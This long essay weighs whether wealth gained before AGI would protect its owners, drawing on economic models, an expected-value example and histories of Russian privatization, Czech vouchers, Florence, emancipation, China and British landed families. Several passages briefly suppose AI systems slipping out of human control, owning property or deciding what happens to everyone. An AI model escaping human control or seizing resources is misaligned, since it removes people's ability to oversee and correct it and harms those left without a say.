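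But progress also raises the floor. If AI doubled productivity, the floor would double to 24.5%, and a required return of 19% would no longer stop accumulation. If AI pushed the weight a up to 0.70, the floor would be 49%, well above Albrecht's 33%. In this simple model, then, his objection holds if AI takes over a moderate part of the economy but not if it takes over most of it. Albrecht could also argue that returns would eventually fall as land and energy ran short, however many robots there were. Trammell and Patel partly agree. They think the share of income going to natural resources, about 5% today, could stay low for a long time, but would presumably rise to 100% once robot factories and solar panels had filled the world, making landowners the final winners.

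The AI policy researcher Séb Krier reached basically the same conclusion as Albrecht, who sums it up by calling the zero-labor outcome a knife-edge. Strictly speaking, it is a threshold, because in the example it occurs at any required return under 12.25%, while a knife-edge result requires one exact value. Krier makes a better point in a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Dos Capital*. He says that forecasts about the far future rest on many layers of assumptions, and that readers lose sight of how many of them could change the prediction on their own.

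However, a freeze doesn't require a capital share of 100%. The last column of the table shows how many years of full wages it would take to buy an average worker's portion of the capital. This rises from a year and a half at the start to nearly ten years when the capital share reaches 64%, even though wages have almost doubled by then. People could still rise by working, but it would take much longer, and heirs would have a far bigger head start.

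### From the capital share to inequality

A high capital share would do little harm if everyone owned the same amount of capital. Trammell and Patel give the American Gini coefficient as 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. They first gave 0.83 for wealth, then lowered it after UBS took the report behind that figure offline. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to around 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

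Rich and poor households own different kinds of assets. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, mostly their own homes, which don't help build or run robots. Company shares are the assets that would gain value. The richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded stock and the bottom half own 1%. From these figures, Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient for stocks above 0.9. Shares in private companies are even more concentrated, and private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

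Trammell and Patel attribute the growth of private companies to the kind of assets businesses now own. An outsider can count a company's trucks but can't easily judge its unpublished technology, and publishing the details would destroy some of its value. Large investors can afford to investigate and so invest early, while small savers have to wait for the company to list on a stock exchange, often after its fastest growth. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to list, which would let a nurse's pension fund invest, though at a much higher price than the first investors paid.

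The argument so far implies a very unequal economy, but not one that keeps getting more unequal. If everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks, saved the same fraction of income and earned the same return, the income Gini would settle at a very high level, such as 0.95. It would keep rising if the rich saved a larger fraction of their income or earned a higher return. A family whose wealth grows two percentage points a year faster than everybody else's doubles its relative wealth roughly every 35 years. According to Trammell and Patel, the falling return on capital would have stopped this process in the past but wouldn't in an automated economy.

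According to the *World Inequality Report 2026*, cited in Basu's *Why a universal basic income is not enough*, the richest 0.001% own three times as much as the poorest half of humanity, and their wealth is growing faster than everyone else's. This doesn't show that AI or capital accumulation is responsible, since founders getting rich from new companies could also explain the trend.

Founders are one of the main reasons the largest existing fortunes don't end up with everything. A successful startup makes its founders and first employees rich, and part of the growth bypasses those fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect this to end when the entrepreneurs are themselves AI systems that somebody owns. Young people would lose their usual way of catching up with the old, which is saving from their wages. A child's position would depend on how much the parents had per child and how much of it they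 passed on, and a family that spent its fortune could never earn it back.

Wealth positions wouldn't strictly freeze, because owners could still overtake one another. Trammell and Patel expect most wealth to end up with people who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk and manage to bind their heirs to do the same. A patient family with a modest fortune could eventually become richer than a spendthrift billionaire. They advise people who care about their rank, rather than how much they can buy, to start accumulating early, join or found private AI companies and take unusually large risks, though these risks will probably ruin them. A quarter of Americans have no wealth to start with.

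Poor countries could also lose their way of catching up with rich ones. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they had plenty of underused workers and could import equipment and know-how. That advantage disappears if equipment no longer needs workers. In simulations by Daniel Björkegren, David Lagakos and Mitchell VanVuren, summarized in e15's *Nerovnost není chudoba*, AI widens the income gap between rich and poor countries by at least 40% in half of the scenarios. The economist Tyler Cowen objects that the result comes from odd assumptions, such as AI making legal services in Africa dramatically cheaper but doing nothing for farming, where it already improves rainfall forecasts and irrigation. He also thinks people in poor countries will be better off in absolute terms, even if the gap widens.

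*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a single economy in which automation proceeds and some households earn persistently better returns than others. Without new taxes, wealth inequality levels off at a Gini of about 0.63, with the top 1% owning about 24% of wealth. It stays there because some wealthy people die and newcomers with little wealth take their place, and because wage earners keep buying shares. Trammell and Patel think advanced AI might remove both of these limits on inequality. Wossnig also tuned his model to resemble today's rich countries, which partly explains its modest result. He is more pessimistic about countries that import their AI. If AI owners collect about an eighth of such a country's output as license fees, foreigners end up owning about 70% of its capital, and he regards that as the conservative case.

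### The salary as a way in

AI might make pay more equal even as wealth positions freeze. Social Europe's *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* describes a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose productivity rose by 15% with an AI assistant, and by around 30% among the least experienced. In another experiment, AI closed about three-quarters of the gap between more and less educated people on a business task. These results count against the idea of an underclass of less able people. An underclass of people without assets could still form, because more equal salaries don't help much if salaries are a small part of income.

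Salaries also determine who comes to own capital. In *The End Of Upward Mobility* (2026), an essay for the magazine *Noema*, Branko Milanović and Nils Gilman warn that AI threatens the meritocracy. Their Italian text in Internazionale, *La classe dominante ai tempi dell’intelligenza artificiale* (2026), starts from James Burnham's 1941 prediction that managers would replace capitalists as the ruling class. They argue that Burnham was wrong because the managers became capitalists themselves. Milanović calls the result homoploutia, in which the same people have the highest wages and the highest incomes from capital. According to HuffPost's *Branko Milanovic, economista*, he estimates that this group makes up about 3% of Americans and 2% of people in countries such as France.

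People can work their way into the class that lives partly on investments, which matters for lock-in. A surgeon or a software engineer, for example, can do it by earning a high salary and saving a good part of it. If AI eliminated high salaries, existing members would keep their shares but hardly anyone could join them, so the top of society would close long before ordinary jobs disappeared. This also explains why well-paid people worry most, since they are halfway through the move from salary to investment income.

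### Premises outside the model

Zvi agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises and calls it basic math, but he objects to the premises they leave unstated. He says the argument assumes that humans will keep owning most of the capital and making sensible decisions about it, though machines can outthink them, that courts will respect property rights at any scale, even when someone owns a galaxy, and that nobody will be able to redistribute very much. If the law let AI systems own property, he argues, the best investors among them would end up with nearly everything, and how humans ranked in wealth would hardly matter.

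In his view, whether extreme inequality lasted would depend on who controlled the government. If voters were still in charge, he would expect them to redistribute enormous wealth. If they weren't, he presumes that AI systems would be in control by default. If a small group of people held power instead, he thinks most such groups would share some of the wealth but let the Gini coefficient approach 1. Great fortunes could compound for generations in a democracy only if voters protected them and didn't tax them much. This is less strange than he suggests, because most rich countries already tax income from capital more lightly than wages, partly because capital can move abroad, and Trammell and Patel expect it to become more mobile. But nobody has tested whether voters would accept this when almost none of them earned a wage.

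Zvi and Patel disagree about whether the result would be bad. Zvi would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to aging even if other people owned galaxies. He concedes, though, that people are often right to fear inequality because wealth turns into power. Patel thinks it would be hard to justify letting Larry Page's heirs own galaxies even if everyone else had $10 million a year.

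For someone deciding whether to pursue a position now, what governments do matters more than the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. A fortune made before AGI is worth most if governments protect it and redistribute little. People without one will be fine if redistribution is generous, and the fortune itself may be worth nothing if governments stop protecting property.

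## Whether wealth gained before AGI would protect its owner

Even if Laine, Trammell and Patel are right that capital will matter more after AGI, an individual still has to decide whether acquiring more of it now is worth the trouble. For example, the engineer from earlier has some savings and could earn an extra million dollars by working punishing hours for five more years. How much the million would help her depends on who holds power after AGI and whether they honor claims to wealth acquired before it.

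Four outcomes cover most of the disagreement, although the future could pass through several of them. If change is slow, people's work keeps its value for an ordinary career, and the million can still pay off a house or let her retire early. Those would be good reasons to save even if no one expected AGI.

The "permanent underclass" meme describes a future in which the rich rule. Machines do nearly all the work, courts still honor shares bought before AGI, and nobody redistributes much wealth. If the economy grows a hundredfold and an investor's holdings keep pace, her $1 million becomes $100 million, while a neighbor who saved nothing lives on whatever the owners give away.

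In shared abundance, machines also do the work, but governments or well-meaning AI systems spread the proceeds widely enough for everyone to live well. The million buys status and a few things whose supply is fixed. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander's reply to Laine on Astral Codex Ten, mentions land on Earth and authentic old art.

If humans lose control of AI, systems that nobody can direct will decide what happens to everyone. The LessWrong post *On owning galaxies* criticizes the idea that AI shares will one day buy moons. A comment on the post defends taking property rights seriously but agrees that "if AI is misaligned, obviously nobody gets anything." In that case, the owner would benefit only from the part of her million she had spent beforehand.

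*Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* recommends taking the family trip to Italy now. If AGI goes well, the money saved will improve life in 2040 much less than the trip would today, and if it goes badly, the family may not be alive to spend it. This advice is sensible if AGI leads to shared abundance or loss of control, but it leaves out slow change and rule by the rich, the two outcomes in which savings pay off.

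Someone could accept all of Laine's claims about capital and still think it a mistake to save for life after AGI. The new economy might run on commands and have little use for money. A war or a coup could break the link between what people own before AGI and after it. An extra dollar does little for a person who already has all she needs. Laine agrees with much of this. He would advise people who aren't working on AI to put social connections ahead of money, because those keep their value in any future with people in it.

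### Whether owners could keep their shares

The blogger Fernando Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (2026), argues that shares won't protect even billionaires. He assumes that AI can do all mental and physical work at least as well as people and more cheaply. He pictures the resulting society as a pyramid, with machines doing the work at the base. The state at the top has a monopoly on violence, so property rights are whatever it chooses to enforce. Between them is a thin layer of shareholders who no longer contribute anything. Aristocrats used to supply the army's officers, but machines can plan and fight wars, and the government can use them directly for anything else it wants done.

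The shareholders may be safe until the state badly needs what they own. In Borretti's example, a government fighting a war for survival requisitions aircraft and factories, and the owners sue. The owners have no army, and the unemployed majority doesn't want to defend them, so the government arrests them and takes their shares. Production continues because the same AI systems run the same factories for a new board.

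Countries that respect property usually grow richer than countries that seize it, which gives states a reason to protect owners. Borretti argues that this holds today because people create the wealth, and they work less hard if they expect the state to take the results. An obedient AI system would go straight back to work after an expropriation, like bees after a beekeeper has taken the honey.

His argument extends Laine's point about workers to owners. A government that no longer needs people's labor also doesn't need people who only own things. The engineer would be especially exposed because her million dollars buys a claim that somebody else has to enforce. In a company worth a trillion dollars, that claim would be one millionth of the shares.

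Borretti argues that countries in conflict would gain by leaving more government decisions to AI, because officials sleep, think slowly and know a fraction of the information available to AI. Eventually the officials would only choose from lists of options that AI systems had prepared. The past success of democracies against dictatorships doesn't reassure him, since humans ran both. He also doubts that alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, would solve the problem, because even benevolent AI could exterminate people at any time.

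Borretti's argument is weakest where it draws a sharp line between the state and the rich. He says that the rich have little political power, but legislators and generals own shares too, and would lose by a general seizure. He also allows that an economy in which people keep a useful role alongside AI might outperform one run by machines alone, in which case the old reason to respect property would remain. And if the state confiscated shares in 2050, the engineer would still have benefited from them until then. The essay gives good reasons to doubt that shares will protect anyone forever, but weaker ones to think that they would be worthless in the first decade after AGI.

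Owners could also lose their wealth even if every law stayed in force. Investors can protect it only if they know what they own and notice when someone takes it. Parties with better AI could use deals that ordinary shareholders don't understand to move value out of their shares legally. For example, a company with ties to the majority owners might buy out everyone else at a suspiciously low price, or an AI company might hire its most important investors and pay them huge salaries instead of dividends. The law already forbids crude versions of these deals, so the danger lies in more sophisticated ones.

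Convincing fakes would make such losses harder to detect. If anyone can forge the news, an owner's account statements and the voice on the phone, she can't tell whether her shares have collapsed in value or somebody has stolen them, so she can't sue. Large funds have some defense because they can afford lawyers and investigators. Since they own the same shares as small savers, their defense also protects her, but only as long as she can trust what they tell her.

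*Against the permanent underclass*, another LessWrong post, argues that visible wealth could make its owner a target. If one group won control of the strongest AI, its obvious next step would be to shut down all rival AI development, which would ruin the rivals' shareholders. As long as anyone could still overthrow the group, it would also have a reason to move against people with money and standing. A senior position at the winning company would be safer than money, but the lead changes often, and no AI company could resist a few dozen armed men sent by a government. The threat is greater for billionaires than for the engineer, who would be one of millions of people with similar savings.

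Even with secure property rights, she would have to own the right things. When anyone can rent expert labor, profits may go to whatever is still scarce, such as chip factories, electricity or rare earth minerals. These are all capital, so Laine could be right about capital as a whole even if many owners of capital lost out. Astral Codex Ten notes that the computing revolution failed to enrich IBM and the internet failed to enrich Yahoo. Alexander thinks even the chip designer Nvidia is vulnerable, because superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) could do its purely intellectual work. He prefers index funds, since the possible gains are so large that it seems silly to risk missing them by trying to pick winners.

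### How likely, and how bad, rule by the rich would be

Alexander thinks that few futures end in rule by the rich. On Astral Codex Ten he compared those futures to a tiny shoreline between an ocean of total annihilation and a continent of plenty. His reply to Laine lists eight reasons why wealth positions might not freeze, some of them close to science fiction. He finds one of them, taxation, "pretty likely". He argues that voters accept great fortunes today partly because capitalism makes the economy grow, and that they might be less generous to immortal owners who do nothing. If taxes kept fortunes growing more slowly than the economy, wealth would eventually even out.

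He also argues that people who start with nothing could become rich by saving. If investments grew a thousandfold in the first year and everyone received a basic income of $50,000, someone who invested half of it would have $25 million a year later. The engineer's extra million would be worth $1 billion, so she would keep her lead, but nobody who saved would be poor.

Séb Krier objects that the meme ignores law, democracy and rights. His objection also applies to the engineer's savings, because the institutions that would make her shares worth something are largely the ones that would protect a nurse who owns none. A country whose courts can uphold a shareholder's claim against a government with an army of machines probably holds real elections too, and voters without wages would have good reason to tax shareholders. But property law can survive without majority rule, as it did in Britain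 throughout the 19th century, when most adults could not vote.

Alexander also claims that most people would live well even if the rich ruled. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*, he calculates that anyone with $25,000 in the stock market now would have $2.5 million after the economy had grown a hundredfold. Keeping people without savings as well off as they are today would then require others to give up about 1% of all wealth, or 0.0001% after millionfold growth. Americans redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government. Amodei, who could become one of the richest owners, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth.

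How far charity would go depends on the amount of growth. The 16 doublings that Laine calculates in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* would multiply American billionaires' fortunes nearly 70,000-fold, and 1% of those fortunes would then be about $500,000 per person. On his figures, if the fortunes grew only a hundredfold, 1% would come to about $6 trillion, or a single payment of about $750 per person.

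So unless growth is enormous, Alexander's optimism depends mainly on governments, which look after their own citizens first. Unlike an American nurse, a nurse in Manila would have no claim on American taxes, so their personal savings could matter a great deal.

Rank might also matter more than Alexander expects. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario, offered as a recommendation, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In its epilogue, people can sell their claims to resources in space, so those who were rich before AGI end up with far more of them. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that such wealth would buy years of life as well as luxuries. Staying alive takes energy, so the owner of 1,000 galaxies could live about 1,000 times as long as the owner of one. A comment on *By default, capital will matter more than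 ever after AGI* makes a similar point about money that can buy intelligence, health and willpower. If they are right, extra wealth would always be useful, but this is a very speculative reason to work longer hours now.

### What money buys during the transition

A better argument for racing to secure a position concerns the years before any of these outcomes arrives. AI could take over the engineer's profession long before the economy has grown a hundredfold. Alexander concedes that workers in the first industries affected may have a very bad time that outlasts their savings, and he thinks this period is worth saving for.

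Todd (2024), in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, recommends large savings as a buffer against a collapse in wages. He also suggests long-term fixed-rate debt, which could pay off in an AI boom, and citizenship in a country likely to control AI wealth. Money helps with most such preparations. Someone with savings can retrain for two years, move abroad, leave an employer they consider reckless or support a campaign to tax AI companies. Even *Against the permanent underclass* grants that money is mostly better to have than not.

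However, most of this safety comes from the first few hundred thousand dollars. A commenter on *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* says the value of extra money drops sharply once a person can live on investments for life. Alexander thinks that going from a six-figure to an eight-figure fortune buys little more than pride, though he allows that a literal oligarch would have new options. For an engineer who already has several years' expenses saved, the extra million is more than she needs for safety, but buying real influence over a government would take far more.

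### An example with numbers

A rough calculation shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose, for illustration, that slow change has a 50% chance, shared abundance 25%, loss of control 15% and rule by the rich 10%. Suppose also that the million has a value of 1 under slow change, just enough to make up for the engineer's five years of overwork. Its value is 0.1 under shared abundance and 0 after a loss of control.

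Under rule by the rich, let staying out of the underclass be worth 20, because it would affect her whole life and her children's. The million earns that score only if it makes the difference between falling into the underclass and escaping it. It makes no difference if the state takes her shares, if charity would have kept her comfortable anyway, or if her existing savings were enough. Say that it makes the difference one time in four, so that its average value in this outcome is 5. Then:

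0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.025

The overwork is just about worth it. Nearly half of the total comes from an outcome with a one-in-ten chance. The table shows the result for different chances of rule by the rich, with the other three outcomes kept in the same proportions to each other, and for different assumptions about how often the million makes the difference. The overwork is worth it wherever the result is above 1.

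| Chance of rule by the rich | Million always makes the difference | One time in four | One time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 2.53 | 1.03 | 0.63 |
| 30% | 6.41 | 1.91 | 0.71 |

The engineer should accept the overwork even at a 3% chance of rule by the rich, if the million were certain to make the difference. If the million makes the difference one time in 20, the overwork would break even only if rule by the rich were certain. Borretti and Alexander both belong in that last column, Borretti because he expects the state to take her shares and Alexander because he expects her to be comfortable without them.

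A hard transition would raise the score for shared abundance. If she needed the million to get through a bad decade first, it might score 1 there too, and the total in the first calculation would rise from 1.025 to 1.25. If she already had ten years' expenses saved, the score should stay near 0.1. The calculation also ignores any effect of her own work on the chance of losing control of AI. For the nurse with no savings, the first $25,000 would probably change the outcome far more often than the engineer's extra million would, and earning it would take much less than five years of overwork.

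## Earlier periods when ownership was settled quickly

According to the meme, a few years will decide who owns what for generations. Russia in the 1990s is the closest modern case. Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman (2017) estimate in *From Soviets to Oligarchs* that in 1990 the Russian state's net wealth was about 300% of national income, while private wealth was a little over 100%. By 2015 the proportions had roughly reversed, and most of the fall in public wealth came between 1991 and 1995. Several men who moved quickly in those years became some of the richest people in the world.

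### What happened to the vouchers

The Russian government started by offering every citizen, children included, a privatization voucher with a face value of 10,000 rubles for a small fee. From October 1992 people could collect their vouchers and bid them for shares in a company, hand them to an investment fund or sell them for cash. The vouchers expired in mid-1994, by which time roughly 15,000 medium-sized and large companies had gone through the auctions. Most of each company's shares were usually not auctioned, because the most popular of the official plans let managers and workers first buy 51% at a low price. The managers often ended up controlling the workers' shares as well.

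Many families sold their vouchers because they needed the money. Prices rose about 1,500% in 1992 and 900% in 1993, which wiped out Soviet-era savings, while pensions and low wages lagged behind. The poorer half of the population's share of national income fell from about 30% in 1990–91 to less than 10% in 1996. Few people knew how to price a voucher. Novokmet and colleagues think these conditions let small groups buy up large quantities cheaply.

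Holding on to shares would not have helped for a long time. *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (Treisman, 2010) puts the value of the whole Russian stock market in late 1995 at about $19 billion, or roughly $130 for each of 148 million Russians. An equal division would have given a family of four about $500. By 2005 the market was worth $549 billion, nearly $4,000 per person. Most of the gain went to people who could leave their money invested for ten years, which a family that had just lost its savings could not do.

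Ordinary Russians did keep their homes. Tenants could take ownership of their flats for free, and many waited until the late 1990s or the 2000s to do it. Private housing grew from less than 50% of national income in 1990 to about 200% in 2015. Recorded financial assets never rose much above 70–80% of national income, and rich Russians held about the same amount offshore. A flat is useful to the person living in it, and this offer had no early deadline. Both differences matter for any plan to hand out shares in AI.

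### The loans-for-shares auctions

By 1995 the Russian government was desperate for cash, parliament had banned the sale of state shares in oil companies, and the Communist candidate looked likely to beat President Boris Yeltsin in the following year's election. The banker Vladimir Potanin proposed a way around the ban. Selected businessmen would lend the government about $800 million in total and manage blocks of shares in 12 large state companies in return. If the government did not repay by September 1996, each lender could auction its block and keep 30% of any profit. The government did not repay, and the lenders mostly sold the shares to themselves.

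They made sure few others could bid. On the day of the auction for Surgutneftegaz, an oil company based in a remote Siberian town, the local airport closed, and the company's own pension fund won. In the last auction, for control of the oil company Sibneft, two linked bidders offered slightly more than the minimum and the organizers rejected a rival on a technicality, according to The Moscow Times' *Auctions Were Loans For Buddies*.

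Treisman compared what the state received with the stock-market value of each stake in October 1995:

| Company | Stake | State received | Market value of stake | Discount | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yukos (oil) | 45% | $160m | $291m | 45% | Mikhail Khodorkovsky |
| Sibneft (oil) | 51% | $107m | $128m | 16% | Boris Berezovsky |
| Norilsk Nickel | 38% | $230m | $264m | 13% | Vladimir Potanin |
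| LUKoil (oil) | 5% | $41m | $383m | 89% | its own managers |
| Surgutneftegaz (oil) | 40% | $88m | $288m | 69% | its own managers |

Mining Journal's *There is a certain unfairness in treating those deals as evil* gives the price of Norilsk Nickel as $170 million, the figure people usually quote. That was the original loan, and the state received more when the shares were sold on.

Treisman accepts that the auctions looked corrupt but thinks their importance has been greatly exaggerated. Governments in emerging markets typically sell shares about 34% below the market price, so most of the discounts to the three outsiders were ordinary. Those discounts came to about $185 million, while the Soviet-era managers of LUKoil and Surgutneftegaz received discounts of $542 million. The winner of Surgutneftegaz also had to pay $227 million of the company's tax arrears, more than its $200 million discount.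 All the stakes together made up 8–10% of the stock market. The state gave away more than this in the gas monopoly Gazprom alone, in exchange for vouchers.

The buyers also took a risk. Berezovsky looked for foreign partners and found none. By one account, the investor George Soros called the Sibneft stake worthless because the Communists would win and cancel the auctions. After Yeltsin's victory, the new owners still had to take control from hostile managers and deal with enormous debts. At the end of 1999, all of Yukos was worth $235 million, about a third of its 1995 value.

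This defense relies on the market price, which is a weak measure of what the stakes were worth. Few Russian shares were trading in 1995, and buyers normally pay extra for a block large enough to control a company. More than once, a disqualified bidder tore open his envelope to show an offer tens or hundreds of millions of dollars above the winner's. Treisman notes that some of these bidders may not have had the money, but at least a few of the stakes would probably have sold for more in an honest sale.

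His figures also show that people could still get rich in Russia after 1995. A basket of Russian shares bought in November 1995 would have been worth about 35 times as much by May 2008, and one bought after the market had crashed in September 1998 would have been worth 56 times as much. The later buyer needed cash and the nerve to buy when most Western investors were leaving, but no political connections.

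Of the 87 Russians on *Forbes*' list of billionaires in 2008, only eight had anything to do with the loans-for-shares scheme. This makes the scheme less important, but the 1990s still mattered, because several of the others also acquired their companies then. They included Soviet officials and factory managers who were already running those companies. Being in a good position before the opportunity arose often mattered more than acting quickly.

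Novokmet and colleagues estimate that the richest Russians hold a larger share of their country's wealth than the richest people in China or France do, and a share similar to or above that of the richest Americans. They call these estimates fragile because Russia has no wealth tax, inheritance tax or reliable wealth survey, so they had to rely on the *Forbes* list of billionaires. Between 2005 and 2015, the fortunes of Russian billionaires on the list equaled 25–40% of national income, against 5–15% in the United States, Germany and France. In the 1990s they had been very small. The companies changed hands in a few years, but the great fortunes came a decade later, with higher commodity prices and better management.

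### Who kept what they had won

The three outsiders in the table ended up in different positions. Potanin is still the largest shareholder in Norilsk Nickel. Berezovsky fell out with President Vladimir Putin and left Russia in 2000. His former partner Roman Abramovich took over Sibneft and sold it back to the state in 2005 for about $13 billion. Berezovsky later lost a lawsuit against Abramovich in London.

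Khodorkovsky did best for a while. Guriev and Rachinsky (2005), in *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism*, put his wealth at $24.4 billion, about twice Abramovich's. He had improved Yukos a great deal, and its market value rose more than fiftyfold between 1996 and 2003. He had also been funding opposition parties. In October 2003 the authorities arrested him, and tax officials sent Yukos bills that eventually exceeded $20 billion. To collect, the state auctioned the company's main oil-producing unit to an unknown shell company, which the state oil company Rosneft bought within days. Yukos went bankrupt, and Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison. Western banks that had lent to Yukos argued with Rosneft over who should repay them (GlobalCapital, *Yukos cloud over Russia loans*).

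The seizure of Yukos didn't abolish private fortunes. Novokmet and colleagues conclude that Russia seems to tolerate extreme inequality as long as the billionaires appear loyal to the state. But an owner with legal title and a well-run company could still lose everything, and according to Treisman, the success of these companies attracted Putin's associates. This is a precedent for Borretti's prediction that a state will take shares when it wants them, although the Russian state took Yukos from one disobedient owner and left most of the others alone.

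Moving wealth abroad gave only partial protection. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague awarded Yukos's former majority owners about $50 billion, which they have been trying to collect ever since. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Britain froze Abramovich's British assets, including Chelsea Football Club.

### The Czech alternative

Vouchers alone don't explain what happened in Russia, because Czechoslovakia used them too. In 1992 any adult there could buy a book of 1,000 points for about a week's wages and use the points to bid for shares. A second round followed in the Czech Republic. Holders couldn't legally sell the points, so nobody had to sell them for grocery money before owning any shares.

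Most people handed their points to investment funds, many of which belonged to banks that the state still partly owned. Viktor Kožený ran the best-known independent funds. He called his company Harvard, though it had no connection with the university, promised a tenfold return within about a year, and later left for the Bahamas. Shares gave people no power over fund and company managers, some of whom drained the businesses they controlled, a practice Czechs named "tunneling".

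Even so, inequality rose less in the Czech Republic, Poland and Hungary than in Russia. By about 2015 the top 1% received roughly 10–14% of income in those three countries and 20–25% in Russia. Novokmet and colleagues link Russia's higher figure to the speed of its privatization and the monetary and political chaos around it. They also cite researchers who think that the prospect of joining the European Union strengthened the rule of law in Eastern Europe. Part of the gap exists because foreigners, Germans in particular, own much of Eastern Europe's capital, so the profits don't appear in the incomes of the Czech or Hungarian rich.

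### How long families stay on top

Russia's new owners have had their companies for about thirty years, too short a time to show whether positions last for generations. Florence has a much longer record. In 1427, the city surveyed the property and occupation of every household. In *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, Barone and Mocetti (2021) used surnames to link those households to people paying tax in Florence in 2011. They estimated typical earnings and wealth for each surname in 1427, then checked whether people whose surnames had higher earnings or wealth then were also better off in 2011.

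People whose presumed ancestors were at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 earn about 5% more today than those whose ancestors were at the 10th. The gap in real estate wealth is about 12%. The elasticity of earnings is about 0.04, which means that people whose ancestors earned 10% more earn about 0.4% more today.

Although that is small for a family, it is surprisingly large for a society. If each generation kept half of its parents' relative advantage, only about a millionth would remain after twenty generations. Each would have to keep about 85% for 4% to remain. Barone and Mocetti think mobility was much lower in the 15th century than it is now, and that grandparents matter as well as parents. They also found that descendants of lawyers, bankers, goldsmiths, and doctors and pharmacists were more likely to be in the same occupation. A shared surname does not prove descent, and the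 data leave out families that left the city. However, the results were slightly stronger when they gave more weight to rare surnames, which are better evidence of kinship.

In the American Civil War, by contrast, a rich group suddenly lost its main asset. Enslaved people made up about half of the South's wealth before the war, and emancipation ended slaveholders' claims without compensation almost everywhere. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2019) uses census records to compare white households that were equally rich in 1860 but held different shares of their wealth in slaves. Those that had owned more slaves lost more. Between 1860 and 1870, wealth fell by 38% for the median white household in the South and by 75% at the 90th percentile.

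The families of former slaveholders caught up within two generations with white Southerners who had been equally rich. Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021) report that the sons had made up almost all of the difference by 1900 and the grandsons all of it by 1940, although the South as a whole stayed poorer than the North. They find little sign that inherited business skills explained the recovery, and point instead to marriages and other ties among elite families, which helped former slaveholders invest in new ventures and move into office work.

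Most former slaveholders also kept their land, because proposals to divide the estates among freed people had failed by 1866. Southern states then passed vagrancy laws and other measures that limited where freed people could work, which held down landowners' labor costs. The four million people who had been enslaved began their freedom with almost no property, and their situation resembles that of the feared underclass far more closely than the planters' does.

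Wealth without connections may not last nearly as well. Ager and colleagues cite a study by Hoyt Bleakley and Joseph Ferrie of Georgia's 1832 lottery for valuable plots of land. The winners' wealth did not carry over to the next generation. A lottery prize is different from a fortune someone has worked for, but the result gives the engineer reason not to assume that a single windfall will settle her grandchildren's position.

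China's revolution went much further than emancipation did. The Communists took the landlords' land, and during the Cultural Revolution they also tried to keep the old elite's children out of higher education. In *Persistence through Revolutions* (2020), Alberto Alesina and co-authors combined archival records with modern census and survey data to trace these families. The revolutions leveled incomes and schooling for a generation, yet grandchildren of the old elite now earn about 16% more than other people and have about 11% more years of schooling. The economists attribute this to knowledge and values that parents passed on at home, and to family networks that survived. The rebound came after markets and universities had reopened, when those advantages could again help people earn more and get more schooling.

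Britain's landed families declined without a revolution. In the 1870s some 7,000 people owned about four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. Cheap grain from the American prairies then pushed down farm prices and rents. As more working men gained the vote, Parliament introduced a new estate duty in 1894, and by 1919 the top rate was 40%. Many families sold their land. Those with land in the right places prospered, above all the Grosvenors, whose fields had become Mayfair and Belgravia in central London. Some of the other families also stayed wealthier than most. Barone and Mocetti cite work by Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins that found a significant correlation between the wealth of English families five generations apart.

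### The Great Leveler and its critics

*The Intelligence Curse* relies on Walter Scheidel's *The Great Leveler* (2017), a history of inequality from the Stone Age to the present. Scheidel identifies four forces that reduce inequality: mass-mobilization war, revolution, state collapse and plague. Each destroys the wealth of the rich or makes workers scarce. In Japan, one of his clearest cases, the top 1%'s share of income fell from about 20% in 1938 to about 6% in 1945. He argues that peaceful reforms have seldom reduced inequality this much.

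Russia's top 10% received 45–50% of income in 1905 and only 20–25% under Soviet rule, which fits the argument. But their share was back above 45% by 1996, so the leveling lasted only as long as the regime that imposed it. The Soviet case also shows that inequality can rise steeply when a state collapses, if the state was the main owner and insiders can take its property.

The main objection comes from *Richer and More Equal* (2024), in which the economist Daniel Waldenström argues that wealth in the West became more equal during the 20th century mostly because ordinary people acquired homes and pensions, and much less because war and taxes destroyed fortunes at the top. Neutral Sweden followed a similar path. Scheidel can answer that the wars made voters and elites accept policies they had resisted before. Novokmet and colleagues broadly agree, and add that the Bolshevik Revolution frightened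 Western elites into concessions.

The objection matters less to the underclass argument than it first appears to, because in Waldenström's account people bought their homes and paid into their pensions out of rising wages. If AGI ends wages, people would also lose this peaceful way of building wealth unless governments gave them assets or income directly, which has no close precedent.

### What the lasting positions had in common

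Lasting ownership required secure property law, among other things. Florentine and British families could pass on land because courts would enforce their heirs' claims, whereas Khodorkovsky's title to Yukos depended on his relations with the Kremlin. Secure title did not guarantee value, though, and English wheat land lost value even when its owners' title was secure.

Skills and networks that families could hand down mattered even more after a disaster. Both helped the Chinese elite recover, and networks in particular helped the Southern planters. The remaining condition for keeping wealth was political protection. Southern landowners largely wrote their own labor laws after the war, and Russian billionaires stayed safe through political loyalty. Britain's landowners lost much of their political protection as the electorate grew.

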